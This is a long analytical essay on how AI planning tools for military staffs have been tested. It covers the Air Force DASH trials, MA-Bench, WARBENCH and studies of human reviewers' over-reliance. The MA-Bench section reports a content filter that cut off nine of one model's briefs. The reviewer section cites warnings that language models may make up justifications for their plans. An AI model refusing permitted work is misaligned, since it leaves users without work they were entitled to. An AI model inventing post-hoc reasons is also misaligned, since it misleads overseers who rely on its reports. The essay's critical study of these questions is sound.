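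DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less reassuring in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the tools generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Their faults were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

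Both accounts can be true, because equal accuracy means only that the people made many mistakes too. Their mistakes were understandable. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes Air Force crews who had to choose among Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. One sergeant admitted lacking the training to make full use of the other services' systems. Matching people who are working outside their field is a fairly low standard. An error rate also counts obvious blunders and subtle faults equally, although a commander is more likely to act on a subtle one.

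The best available accuracy figure covers only one company, about 70 per cent of whose recommendations were valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said one correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent, but this is an estimate because the corrected version did not take part. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, a crew would face about 90 invalid solutions per problem.

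The reported speed-up also varies by source. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. Claude's figures imply that it was 120 times faster for the whole batch and, as Breaking Defense calculated, 400 times faster per plan. Claude's figures measure only the eight seconds the software took to write ten plans, and a crew would need much longer to read them and decide.

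### 97 per cent against 48 per cent

DASH-3, in September 2025, came closest to planning as a military staff does it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) defines the task. The planner receives a target effect and a weapon system already matched to it, then works out the routes, the order of events and the supporting actions, which for a bomber could include refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. The planner does not decide whether the bomber should attack that target.

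Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for people's plans. This result made the trial well known. Ohlund later explained how much the conditions had differed in Breaking Defense's article *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

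| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Viable plans | 48% | 97% |
| Time | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Whose result | Typical human performance | The best of several tools |
| Briefing material | About 20 pages to read and remember | The same material, which the company had reformatted beforehand |
| Conditions | Deliberate stress and time pressure | The same problems, but no stress |

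Comparing the best tool with typical people favours the software. If seven tools each had a true viable share of 80 per cent and judges graded 30 plans from each, chance alone would raise the best score to about 89 per cent on average. This effect can't explain a gap of 49 points unless the judges graded very few plans, but the winning tool would probably score lower next time. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans or the other tools' scores. The top score is useful to an air force that intends to buy only the best tool, provided it tests that tool again on new problems.

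The company's preparation of the data may matter more. Its staff had standardised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Henley's figure of under a minute evidently leaves out that work, much as CADET's planning time left out entering the outline. Somebody can do the work once, in peacetime, for facts that rarely change, such as a missile's range. In a crisis, new reports arrive in whatever form their authors chose, so the tool's performance would depend on how quickly people or software could convert them.

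The 48 per cent is also a poor estimate of what experienced planners can do. Ohlund deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and gave them an hour for problems involving several services. Most knew air operations best, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also used unclassified approximations of the systems and data they normally work with. Some of this is realistic, because tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war, and software that keeps 20 pages of figures in memory would help them. But the result does not show that the tool would outperform a rested staff at a familiar task.

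The difficulty of the task also makes it hard to tell how much the software improved. Software and people supposedly made errors at similar rates in DASH-1 and DASH-2, but the best tool was far ahead in DASH-3. Better tools or a harder task for the crews could explain the change. Human error rates from the earlier trials would help distinguish these explanations, but the Air Force did not include them in its accounts.

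### Who judged the plans, and by what standard

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, defines "viable" or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the public notice for the trial, says only that assessors would look at decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Its questions include how accurate or error-free the decisions are, so "viable" probably meant free of disqualifying errors.

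The accounts also mention no opponent who read the plans and responded to them. The crews worked in a simulated battle, but the viability scores apparently apply to the plans as proposed, not to how they turned out. If so, a plan that relied on a wrong prediction of the enemy's reaction could still count as viable. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people announced effects such as closed airfields. Claude's example of a fault in DASH-2 was a failure to match sensors to the weather, and such faults may have fewer chances to appear in a trial with little weather data.

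Ohlund said the organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. That is a good sign for tools written so quickly, but it doesn't show how many subtle planning errors the judges would have caught, such as the choice of a sensor that is real and appears correctly in the briefing documents but is unsuitable.

### Why a high viable share can hide a poor plan

A plan is viable if it meets a minimum standard, and the viable share is the proportion of plans that do. Suppose a crew proposes four ways to destroy a radar site. Two would not work, one would work but probably lose three aircraft, and one would work and lose none. A tool proposes 100 plans, of which 97 would work, but each of those would lose at least two aircraft. The tool's viable share is 97 per cent and the crew's is 50 per cent, yet a commander who relied on the tool would lose at least two aircraft, while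 the crew's best plan would lose none.

A developer can also raise the viable share without improving the best plan, by making the software avoid all unusual ideas or generate dozens of small variations on one safe plan. If 90 of 100 plans differ only in take-off times, they pass or fail together, and the commander has far fewer than 100 distinct choices. A tool with a viable share of 60 per cent might be more useful than one with 97 per cent if its list includes an excellent plan and a reliable checker can remove the failures.

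A headquarters can use the share of plans judged viable to estimate roughly how many bad plans its reviewers would have to find. Scoring the plan that the tool ranks first, or the one that a crew chooses after seeing the tool's suggestions, would better measure how much the tool helps a commander. Henley's 97 per cent describes recommendations that the software generated. The article gives no viability figure for crews who worked with the tools, which is how the Air Force says it wants to use them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If the judges passed output like that, some of the plans they rated viable still need work.

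The Air Force Research Laboratory's 2024 notice included the question of whether anyone could measure the utility, cost and risk of a plan. The list of questions for DASH-3 omits this and covers speed, errors, missed decisions, operators' confidence and technical requirements. The omission is understandable, since errors are much easier to count than utility. But without a measure of utility, evaluators can't tell a good plan from one that barely works.

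The trial produced most of the data needed for such a measurement. For each problem, evaluators could pool the plans from all the crews and tools, simulate every plan against the same set of enemy responses, and calculate how far each tool's first choice fell short of the best plan in the pool. This would expose a grossly suboptimal choice whenever another participant had proposed a much better plan, provided the simulation could distinguish the two. It would not reveal a better plan that nobody had proposed.

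### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions from the earlier trials in one experiment, MASH. One tool proposed actions against a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third built plans around the matches. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, says the participants served as "expert evaluators" who tested the software's logic and gave feedback to its developers. Their feedback improves the tools, but it also means they are no longer independent judges of them.

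Linking the tools is a harder test, because errors in one tool's output carry over to the next. If each of three steps were right 97 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time. An early tool can also discard the best weapon, and the next tool may then produce a flawless plan for an inferior one.

Henley reports a marked increase in the volume and quality of plans during the second week but gives no viability figure. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the team could now finish five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one participant's account, and the team had gained a week of practice by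 then.

The next DASH round, in July 2026, dealt with positioning and sustaining forces. According to a procurement site's summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), the tools had to evaluate trade-offs and assess counter-moves. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that the experimentation "focused on game theory" and that crews faced problems with no perfect answer. This moves towards questions that a viability score does not cover. Henley mentions software that measured the decision process in real time, but reports no scores for the plans and does not say whether a live opponent took part.

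Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book, attributes the saving in its title to reliable AI agents and promises real-world results from Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project. The 36 per cent is a marketing claim, since the page describes neither the baseline nor the quality of the resulting plans.

### Fourteen students against two

Two other recent studies compared language models with officers, but neither asked them to write complete plans. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College in which fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way and two others used language-model agents on a Palantir platform. The agents included one for the general analysis, one for enemy and terrain, and one that combined their results. MA-Bench uses checklists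 to test the same stage of planning.

The large team took about five hours (about 70 person-hours), and the small team took two (four person-hours), including an hour to set up the agents. Weist and Kepley found the software's mission and problem statements clearer and more concise than the students'. But the software could not draw the maps and diagrams that such a briefing needs, and its briefing lacked elements such as a risk assessment, which they attribute to gaps in their instructions. The small team therefore saved part of this time by producing a less complete briefing.

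Weist and Kepley rated the software's briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students', or 90 per cent excluding the slides that depended on visuals. On their scale, 100 per cent means an exact match with the students' briefing, so the software would get no credit for improving on the students' mission statement but would get credit for copying their mistakes. Weist taught at the college and Kepley was a student there, and they describe no independent or blind grading. With only one team on each side, the exercise mainly shows that two people with such tools can draft most of the text quickly.

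### Six officers and ten battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compares three language models with two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels. The models and officers all analysed ten battle scenarios with names, dates and places removed. The researchers compared the answers with 300 facts about how the battles went. Their main score, F1, combines precision (the share of statements that were right) with recall (the share of the listed facts that the answer included), and has a maximum of 1.

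The officers scored between 0.847 and 0.893, with a captain scoring highest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.874) and OpenAI's model (0.865) fell within that range, while DeepSeek R1 (0.806) fell below it. Claude took about a minute per scenario, and the second lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes. The researchers ran no significance test, and the 0.019 gap between the best officer and the best model is too small to rank people and models on such a sample.

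They also ran each model five times per scenario and used only the fifth run, because it was the most coherent and complete. They attribute the improvement to repetition, but each run started in a new session, so the model had no memory of earlier runs. Choosing the best-looking run gave the models an advantage the officers did not have.

The battles are a more serious problem. The researchers took all ten from a website of scenarios for miniature wargames and call them historical, but at least two never took place. One is a large battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977, and the other is a Soviet advance against Yugoslavia's defenders in 1969. The "historically verified" facts for these two cannot come from history. The researchers also present the models' failure to recognise the battles as proof that the models were not relying on memory, but that failure is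 unsurprising when the battle never happened.

Everyone, including DeepSeek, picked the right winner in all ten scenarios, so that part of the test could not separate strong analysts from weak ones. The scenarios also gave each side's strategy, so an officer or a model could explain well why a strategy would succeed or fail without being able to devise a better one.

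## Grading against experts' checklists

The study of ten battles scored answers against a list of 300 facts, a simple form of checklist grading. In a fuller form, experts write a rubric, which lists what a sound product must contain and which mistakes it must avoid, and a judge marks each item pass or fail. The rubric replaces one broad question, such as how good a plan is from 1 to 10, with a hundred or more narrow ones. CADET's judges often disagreed on the broad question, and the Air Force has not published what its judges in the DASH trials counted as viable. With a published rubric, outsiders can see what gained or lost each mark.

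Rubrics suit military planning because there is no set of correct answers to grade plans against. The think tank CSIS notes in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* that a military option has to balance risk to the mission against risk to the force while the intelligence keeps changing.

### What MA-Bench tests

The main example is MA-Bench, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published in October 2026. It tests models on mission analysis, the step before COA development, so they never propose a course of action. Each of its ten scenarios is an invented crisis in a real place, described in 10 to 12 staff documents totaling roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. Some of the reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. The model must write a mission analysis brief of at most 3,000 words.

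Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that the company leads the Thunderforge planning project, and Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that it won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May 2026. On the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker's *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (2026) argues that the future of military AI lies in teams of specialised agents and not in larger models alone, a sales argument that fits the low scores for single models.

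Scale AI is also linked to the top scorer, Muse Spark 1.3. Outlook Business' *What Is Muse Spark 1.3?* describes Muse Spark as Meta's model, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would hold 49 per cent of Scale AI. There is no sign that this link affected the result. The main judge was an OpenAI model, a Google model also ranked Muse Spark first, and the researchers released the documents, rubrics, briefs and individual marks for anyone to check.

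### From stated facts to inferred judgements

The ten rubrics contain 1,257 items, between 74 and 170 per scenario. Of these, 1,100 describe something the brief should contain ("required items") and 157 describe a specific mistake ("wrong moves"). Each item belongs to one of three levels, depending on how a reader would reach the answer. The examples for the first and third levels come from a scenario in which the United States acts to protect Cuban civilians, and the example for the second is invented.

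| Level | Example of a required item | Share of required items met |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | The President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | The ships that one document assigns cannot arrive by the date in another | 49% |
| Inferred | Protecting civilians now conflicts with preparing plans for regime change, so the staff must keep the two apart | 33% |

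Items also carry weights. A required item is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance. A wrong move costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The score is

score = (points for required items met − points for wrong moves made) ÷ (total points for all required items)

A perfect brief scores 1, a blank page scores 0, and a brief can score below zero. The table shows five invented items for the river crossing and how one brief did on them.

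| Item | Weight | In the brief? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the brigade must hold the ridge by noon | 9 | No | 0 |
| Recognises that the order implies a river crossing | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives the arrival time of the bridging equipment | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Names the unit on the brigade's left | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Treats an unconfirmed report about the enemy reserve as fact | −9 | Yes | −9 |

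The four required items are worth 18 points in total. The brief meets three of them and earns 9 points, but it loses 9 for the wrong move, so it scores 0 ÷ 18 = 0, the same as a blank page. Without the wrong move, it would score 9 ÷ 18 = 0.5.

A wrong move matters far less in the real rubrics because they have so many required items, worth about 720 points per scenario on average. One critical wrong move therefore lowers the score by little more than 0.01. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues define a critical wrong move as one that "partial credit must not offset", but a brief can offset it exactly by including one more critically important fact. They recognise the problem and report the number of wrong moves separately. A commander should look at that number first, since a single wrong move, such as mistaking a rumour about the enemy reserve for a fact, could ruin the plan.

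### What the models missed

Muse Spark got 62 per cent of the items right, the most of the 20 models tested, and the weakest got 38 per cent. These figures include credit for wrong moves that a brief avoided, so a blank page would get about 12 per cent. Muse Spark met 59 per cent of the required items. Its weighted score was 0.574, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.514. There were only ten scenarios, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 and the order at the top is uncertain.

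The models did best at carrying forward what higher command requires and forbids, meeting 72 per cent of the required items. They met only 31 per cent on the information the commander still needs and 38 per cent on upcoming decisions and places to watch. These gaps are serious for a plan that rests on a predicted enemy reaction. A staff that has not listed the south road as a place to watch may learn too late that the enemy reserve is using it.

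Longer reasoning did not fix this. The researchers ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and no model's score changed by more than 0.08. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter also cut off nine of its 50 briefs, including every one for one scenario. The researchers graded the fragments as they were, reasoning that a headquarters would also face such refusals.

### Why omissions are hard to see

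About 60 per cent of the failed required items were plain omissions. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on the Cuban crisis shows how easily a reader could miss them. A table in the documents lists what each of seven partner governments has offered, with some willing to send patrols and others to take in refugees. The brief cites the paragraph with that table three times but mentions only "willing regional partners". Everything it says about them is true and its citations are correct, but an officer planning where to land refugees would not learn that the Bahamas and Trinidad and Tobago were willing to take them, on terms still to be arranged.

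A reader can find a false statement in a brief by comparing each sentence with its source. To notice an omission, the reader needs to know what the brief should contain, from a checklist, from experience or from reading all the documents. Missing inferences are even harder to notice, because they are not in the documents either. The same brief lists the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and calls for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explains how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold. A reader would have to make that connection unaided to notice the gap.

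The omission figure is approximate, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by searching the judge's explanations for keywords, which left 28 per cent unclassified. Only 1.6 per cent of the failures involved incorrect or unsupported content, but this does not show that the briefs contained few errors. Required items test whether something is present, so most failures will be omissions. The judge also never sees the documents, so if a brief invents a fuel depot and no item mentions fuel depots, the brief loses no marks.

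The word limit caused some of the omissions. An average scenario has 110 required items, which leaves about 27 words for each. When the researchers removed the limit, scores rose by 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.51 to 0.70, moving into first place. Under the limit, 27 of its 30 briefs had run too long and lost their endings, so the model could produce a good deal of required material that it had failed to fit in. Testing under a limit is still fair, because a military staff also has to choose what to leave out. Dropping the limit would also have encouraged padding, since longer briefs tended to score higher without it.

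### How far the experts agree

A checklist gives reliable marks only if different judges apply it the same way. To test whether they do, four people with credentials in joint military planning marked the same 190 items, 19 in each of ten briefs. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42.

Kappa measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

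Suppose two officers each pass 40 per cent of the items. If they marked at random, they would both pass 16 per cent of the items and both fail 36 per cent, so they would agree on 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 72 per cent, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures*, a medical study, uses a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 as almost perfect.

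So experts often disagreed even on narrow yes-or-no questions with written conditions for passing and failing, and they did not have to decide whether the checklist itself was right. Nobody has tested whether a second group of experts, given the same documents, would write a similar list. Experts' lists might differ more than their marks do, particularly on the inferred judgements. If both groups had learned the same doctrine, agreement between their lists would be weaker evidence that the lists were right.

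### A model as the judge

Marking over a thousand briefs by hand would take too long, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6, as the main judge. Adding it to the panel as a fifth member left kappa almost unchanged, at 0.41. In a stricter comparison, they checked each expert against the majority of the other three. The experts averaged a kappa of 0.52 and the model 0.46, so the model was slightly worse than a typical expert. It may do a little worse on new items, because the researchers chose it from several candidates partly for its results on this sample.

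Two other models, used as judges, ranked the briefs' authors in nearly the same order, and none of the three noticeably favoured models from its own company. But on a shared set of briefs, Claude Opus 5 gave scores about 0.09 higher on average than GPT-5.6 did. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the absolute scores, and a more lenient judge would probably have produced a figure higher than 62 per cent.

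The marks for wrong moves are the least reliable. According to the main judge, the models averaged between three and five wrong moves per brief, about two of them critical, but the expert sample suggests that this is too many. The published percentages imply that, of the 42 wrong-move items in the sample on which the experts had a majority view, the experts found the mistake in 7 and the model judge in 19. If the judge overcounted at that rate throughout, the true average would be between one and two per brief.

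The marking scheme may have caused part of the excess. For a wrong move, "pass" means the brief made the mistake, which also confused the human graders. The judge also lists only failed items, so if it overlooks one, the brief gets credit for a requirement it missed or a penalty for a mistake it avoided. The researchers corrected 13 items with reversed wording before the main test, which may have removed some of the excess. Kappa is also harder to interpret here because it depends on how common positive ratings are, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* notes, and the experts found few of these mistakes. The direct count, 19 against 7, does not have that problem.

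### Checklists for the law of war

*WARBENCH* gives better evidence that a checklist helps a model judge whether a military decision is lawful. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists that set out, for example, how to weigh the expected military gain from an attack against the likely harm to civilians. On 27 test cases, five models matched the human experts' verdict 89 per cent of the time on average with the checklists and 71 per cent without them. The checklists also cut the share of lawful decisions that the models wrongly condemned from 20 to 6 per cent. The sample is small, but all five models did better with the checklists.

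Across the 136 scenarios, legal compliance scores ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for a small model that can run on a laptop. Three of the nine models tested also judged compliance, by majority vote. Unlike MA-Bench, *WARBENCH* does not report whether the judges favoured their own answers.

Checklists work better for law than for mission analysis, because treaties and past cases settle much of what a plan may not do. But a plan can mention every legal limit and still break one. In one scenario, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a plan that discussed proportionality and barred tanks from firing at the building because it might collapse onto the hospital. The same plan ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, even though it described some of those vehicles as likely to be in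 the courtyard. *WARBENCH* separately measures whether a model names the relevant legal limits, and this plan would probably score well. To catch the danger, a judge has to work out what burning fuel could do that close to the hospital.

The *WARBENCH* rubric for tactical quality gives its highest marks for "optimal" timing and allocation of forces, but the judges compare a plan only with the experts' criteria, not with every alternative plan.

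### What "expert level" can mean

MA-Bench shows that a language model can apply an expert checklist about as consistently as experts do, except perhaps for wrong moves. It does not show whether any model can write a mission analysis as well as an expert staff, because the four experts marked the models' briefs but wrote none of their own. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, and they chose to use the experts' time on the rubrics.

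Without briefs written by humans for comparison, nobody can say whether 62 per cent is a good score. If an experienced staff with the same documents and word limit would score 60 per cent, the best model is already at expert level on this test, but it is far behind if the staff would score 90 per cent. A staff would almost certainly score below 100 per cent, because it would have the same 27 words per requirement and the experts disagree about what earns a pass.

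Models did much better in a test at the US Army War College, which used a human standard. Faculty gave four commercial models the college's oral examination and graded them with the rubric they use for students, which has three broad categories: integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). All four models passed, and six of the eight examiners rated them average or better compared with graduating students.

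These models were mostly older than those in MA-Bench, so progress in models cannot explain the better result. The tasks differed, since the examination tests knowledge of strategy rather than analysis of a particular crisis. The type of rubric probably mattered too, because an examiner who grades "strategic thinking" as a whole can give an A-minus to a good answer that omits several things a checklist would require. The examiners also knew they were grading software, and they disagreed widely, with comments ranging from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years". One examiner gave the models grades that averaged in the A range, but predicted below-average to failing grades in a survey afterwards.

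A supplier could truthfully advertise that a model passed a senior officers' examination even if it missed half the items on an MA-Bench checklist. Buyers should therefore ask which task the experts graded, what standard they used, and how well people did on the same task.

A staff college could supply the human baseline that MA-Bench lacks. Ten groups like the fourteen students in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, one for each MA-Bench scenario, would need about 700 person-hours in total. The briefs would come from students working quickly rather than an experienced staff with a week to work, but graders could mark them blind alongside the models' briefs, using the same checklist.

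## What human reviewers can catch

When a headquarters receives a plan from software, a few officers must decide whether to accept it, without a panel of experts or a hundred-item checklist. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Major General Claude as saying after DASH-2 that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check that all the software's plans were viable. How much protection this gives depends on whether the reviewer has the time, information and skill to reject a bad plan, and sometimes does reject one. An officer who has approved 500 plans in a row may have received 500 good ones or may have stopped reading them, and the record of approvals would look the same in both cases.

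### A hundred hours of reading

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need 100 hours to read one company's output, so keeping pace with the software would take 100 officers reading without a break. One officer would need five hours to read the 300 or so solutions to a single problem.

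A reviewer may be able to check a DASH-2 solution in a minute, because it only matches a weapon to a target, but a brigade's plan takes longer. The retired officer who reviewed CADET's plans spent about 20 minutes on each, or three seconds per entry for a matrix of 400 entries. An experienced reader can skim the routine entries, but checking whether a road will carry fuel trucks takes more than three seconds.

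Software can filter its own output. Colonel Ohlund described two arrangements to SIGNAL Media. With a human "in the loop", the person helps work out the decision. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and ranks them by priority, and the person makes some final decisions. If the software presents three solutions for each of the 20 problems, an officer can read them all in an hour.

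Filtering leaves reviewers with a manageable number of plans, but it hides the rest. Suppose the software ranks plans by speed, and the only plan that would lose no aircraft comes 40th out of 300. An officer who reads only the top three can reject any of them, but cannot tell that a far better plan existed.

A filter that removes only plans beyond an aircraft's range or fuel hides little of value, provided its data are right. Ranking plans by merit, however, settles much of the commander's choice in advance, so the commander needs to know what the ranking measures. It would also help if the software showed three distinct plans instead of the three with the highest scores, which may be near copies with the same mistakes.

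### Reading someone else's reasoning

CADET's users had some difficulty understanding its synchronization matrix, although they knew its layout from training. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well only as shorthand for one's own thinking. An officer who writes "artillery hits the north road" remembers the argument behind it, but an officer who reads the same words in CADET's matrix doesn't see the reason for the decision or the alternatives. The size of CADET's matrices made this worse. Kott and colleagues did not test their explanation, but they concluded that such tools need new kinds of display.

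When a staff writes the matrix, an officer can question its authors in person. An officer can question a language model too, but CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that such models may make up justifications and lead users to accept wrong recommendations. If asked why the plan uses the north road, a model may give a fluent answer that has little to do with how it arrived at the plan.

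CADET's users stopped inspecting its plans step by step after the first few, but a few good plans are weak grounds for trust. If one plan in 20 had a serious fault, a user who stopped after inspecting five plans would have a 77 per cent chance of having seen no serious fault (0.95⁵).

### Subtle faults and expert reviewers

Claude said the faults in DASH-2 were subtle rather than blatant, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. An officer with a map can easily find a blatant fault, such as a target beyond the aircraft's range, and a checking program can find it even more easily. The unsuitable sensor that Claude mentioned is harder to find. If a plan assigns a camera to a target under thick cloud, the camera, the target and the timing may each look right separately. To catch the fault, a reviewer has to know that the camera needs a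 clear view, look up the forecast for the hour of the strike, and connect the two.

Even the most experienced officers, who seem the natural choice as reviewers, miss things. The test of Weasel, the program that lists possible enemy courses of action, included one answer known to be incomplete. Hayes and colleagues report that five of the 18 participants repeated the omission after seeing that answer, though they also give the number as three. Only one participant made the same mistake when working by hand. Three of the five were experts, and the study had only five experts in total. If experience made no difference, at least three of the five would be experts about one time in ten, so this is only a hint that experts are more vulnerable.

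*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* similarly reports that participants who said they had more experience with path planning and algorithms were less accurate at checking the software's results. The study suggests participants may have anchored on the wrong answer, meaning they started from it and adjusted too little.

Four of the five participants who repeated Weasel's omission had drafted their own answer before they saw the software's. Only one person made the mistake by hand, so at least three of the four had apparently written a more complete list and then dropped part of it, which is a warning that officers can give up a right answer. Hayes and colleagues describe an earlier study of flight planning, which found that people copied a program's flawed routes less often if they explored the problem themselves first. The Weasel result does not show that drafting first does harm,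 because about two-thirds of the participants would have drafted first in a balanced design.

### Trusting too much and too little

RAID's commanders were not free to reject its general advice. A related DARPA programme, Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control (MDC2), which ran from 2004 to 2007, shows that a good display can make officers overconfident. Soldiers in mock-up vehicles fought simulated battles while receiving a steady flow of sensor data. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer report that commanders judged the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, yet overestimated how complete their picture was. They often failed to notice gaps in sensor coverage, which made ambushes more likely.

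Talking to colleagues did not reliably help commanders understand the battlefield. In one MDC2 experiment, three of seven discussions improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two strengthened a wrong interpretation. These errors were about a battlefield rather than a plan, but reviewers who confer before forming their own views could reinforce one another's mistakes in the same way.

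Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team of staff officers who relied too much on a planning aid. In a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, the team asked Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o, for ideas early in the planning. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it. The players noticed the fault about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call their evidence anecdotal, and they do not say how often teams without software start from a plan they cannot supply.

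In another exercise that month, Army strategists responding to a Chinese cyber-attack ended with a policy far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so officers do sometimes depart from it. But neither they nor the software mentioned Taiwan, and the human facilitator had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise with a 2024 model is weak evidence for that, but it does show that a reviewer and a planner can overlook the same thing.

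Denzel (2026), a planner at US Forces Japan, describes a less obvious kind of over-reliance in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, which draws on sustained use of language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in real campaign planning. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation as if it were a decision. The models tended to produce balanced plans with evenly weighted objectives, which hide the fact that nobody has chosen which objective matters most. A reviewer looking for errors would find none in such a plan, because the problem is that the commander still has to make that choice.

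Officers can also trust software too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion (resistance to advice because it comes from software), especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

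*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its merits better than the public's did. About 45 per cent of the invited cadets volunteered, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

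Both studies are much larger than the Weasel experiment, and they count against the idea that soldiers accept all automated recommendations. But they concern single targets, so the reviewer considers one question at a time. A plan contains hundreds of linked decisions, and an officer who is suspicious of a strike near a school may still not think to check a refuelling stop.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of flawed plans as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. For example, if 30 of every 100 plans from an early tool are flawed and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, six get through. If a later tool produces only five flawed plans in 100, but its users have relaxed and catch 20 per cent of them, four get through. The later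 tool produces one-sixth as many flawed plans, but the number that reach the troops falls by only a third.

### More options and smaller staffs

Kott and colleagues are more hopeful about planning aids, which they expect to free officers to explore more options. Denzel's account offers some support. The planners in Japan could generate several competing descriptions of their headquarters' role and see where each failed, because each new version took almost no effort. Every version gave too little weight to one of the headquarters' roles, so the planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme.

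The officers' review was meaningful, since they rejected every answer the software gave and learned something from each. But they had time to think, which campaign planning allows, and knew their headquarters well enough to see what each version distorted. A brigade under attack would lack these conditions. Weasel's results also support the hopeful view. Its less experienced users produced significantly better answers with the program than without it, close to the experts' level, and average quality did not fall even in the scenario with the flawed answer.

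Richards and Arrington propose using the time saved to cut staffs. Smaller, more expert headquarters could disperse more easily and would give off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. They would shrink the part of the staff that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They also warn that a headquarters with too little expertise and redundancy may not survive the loss of a section chief or a network link.

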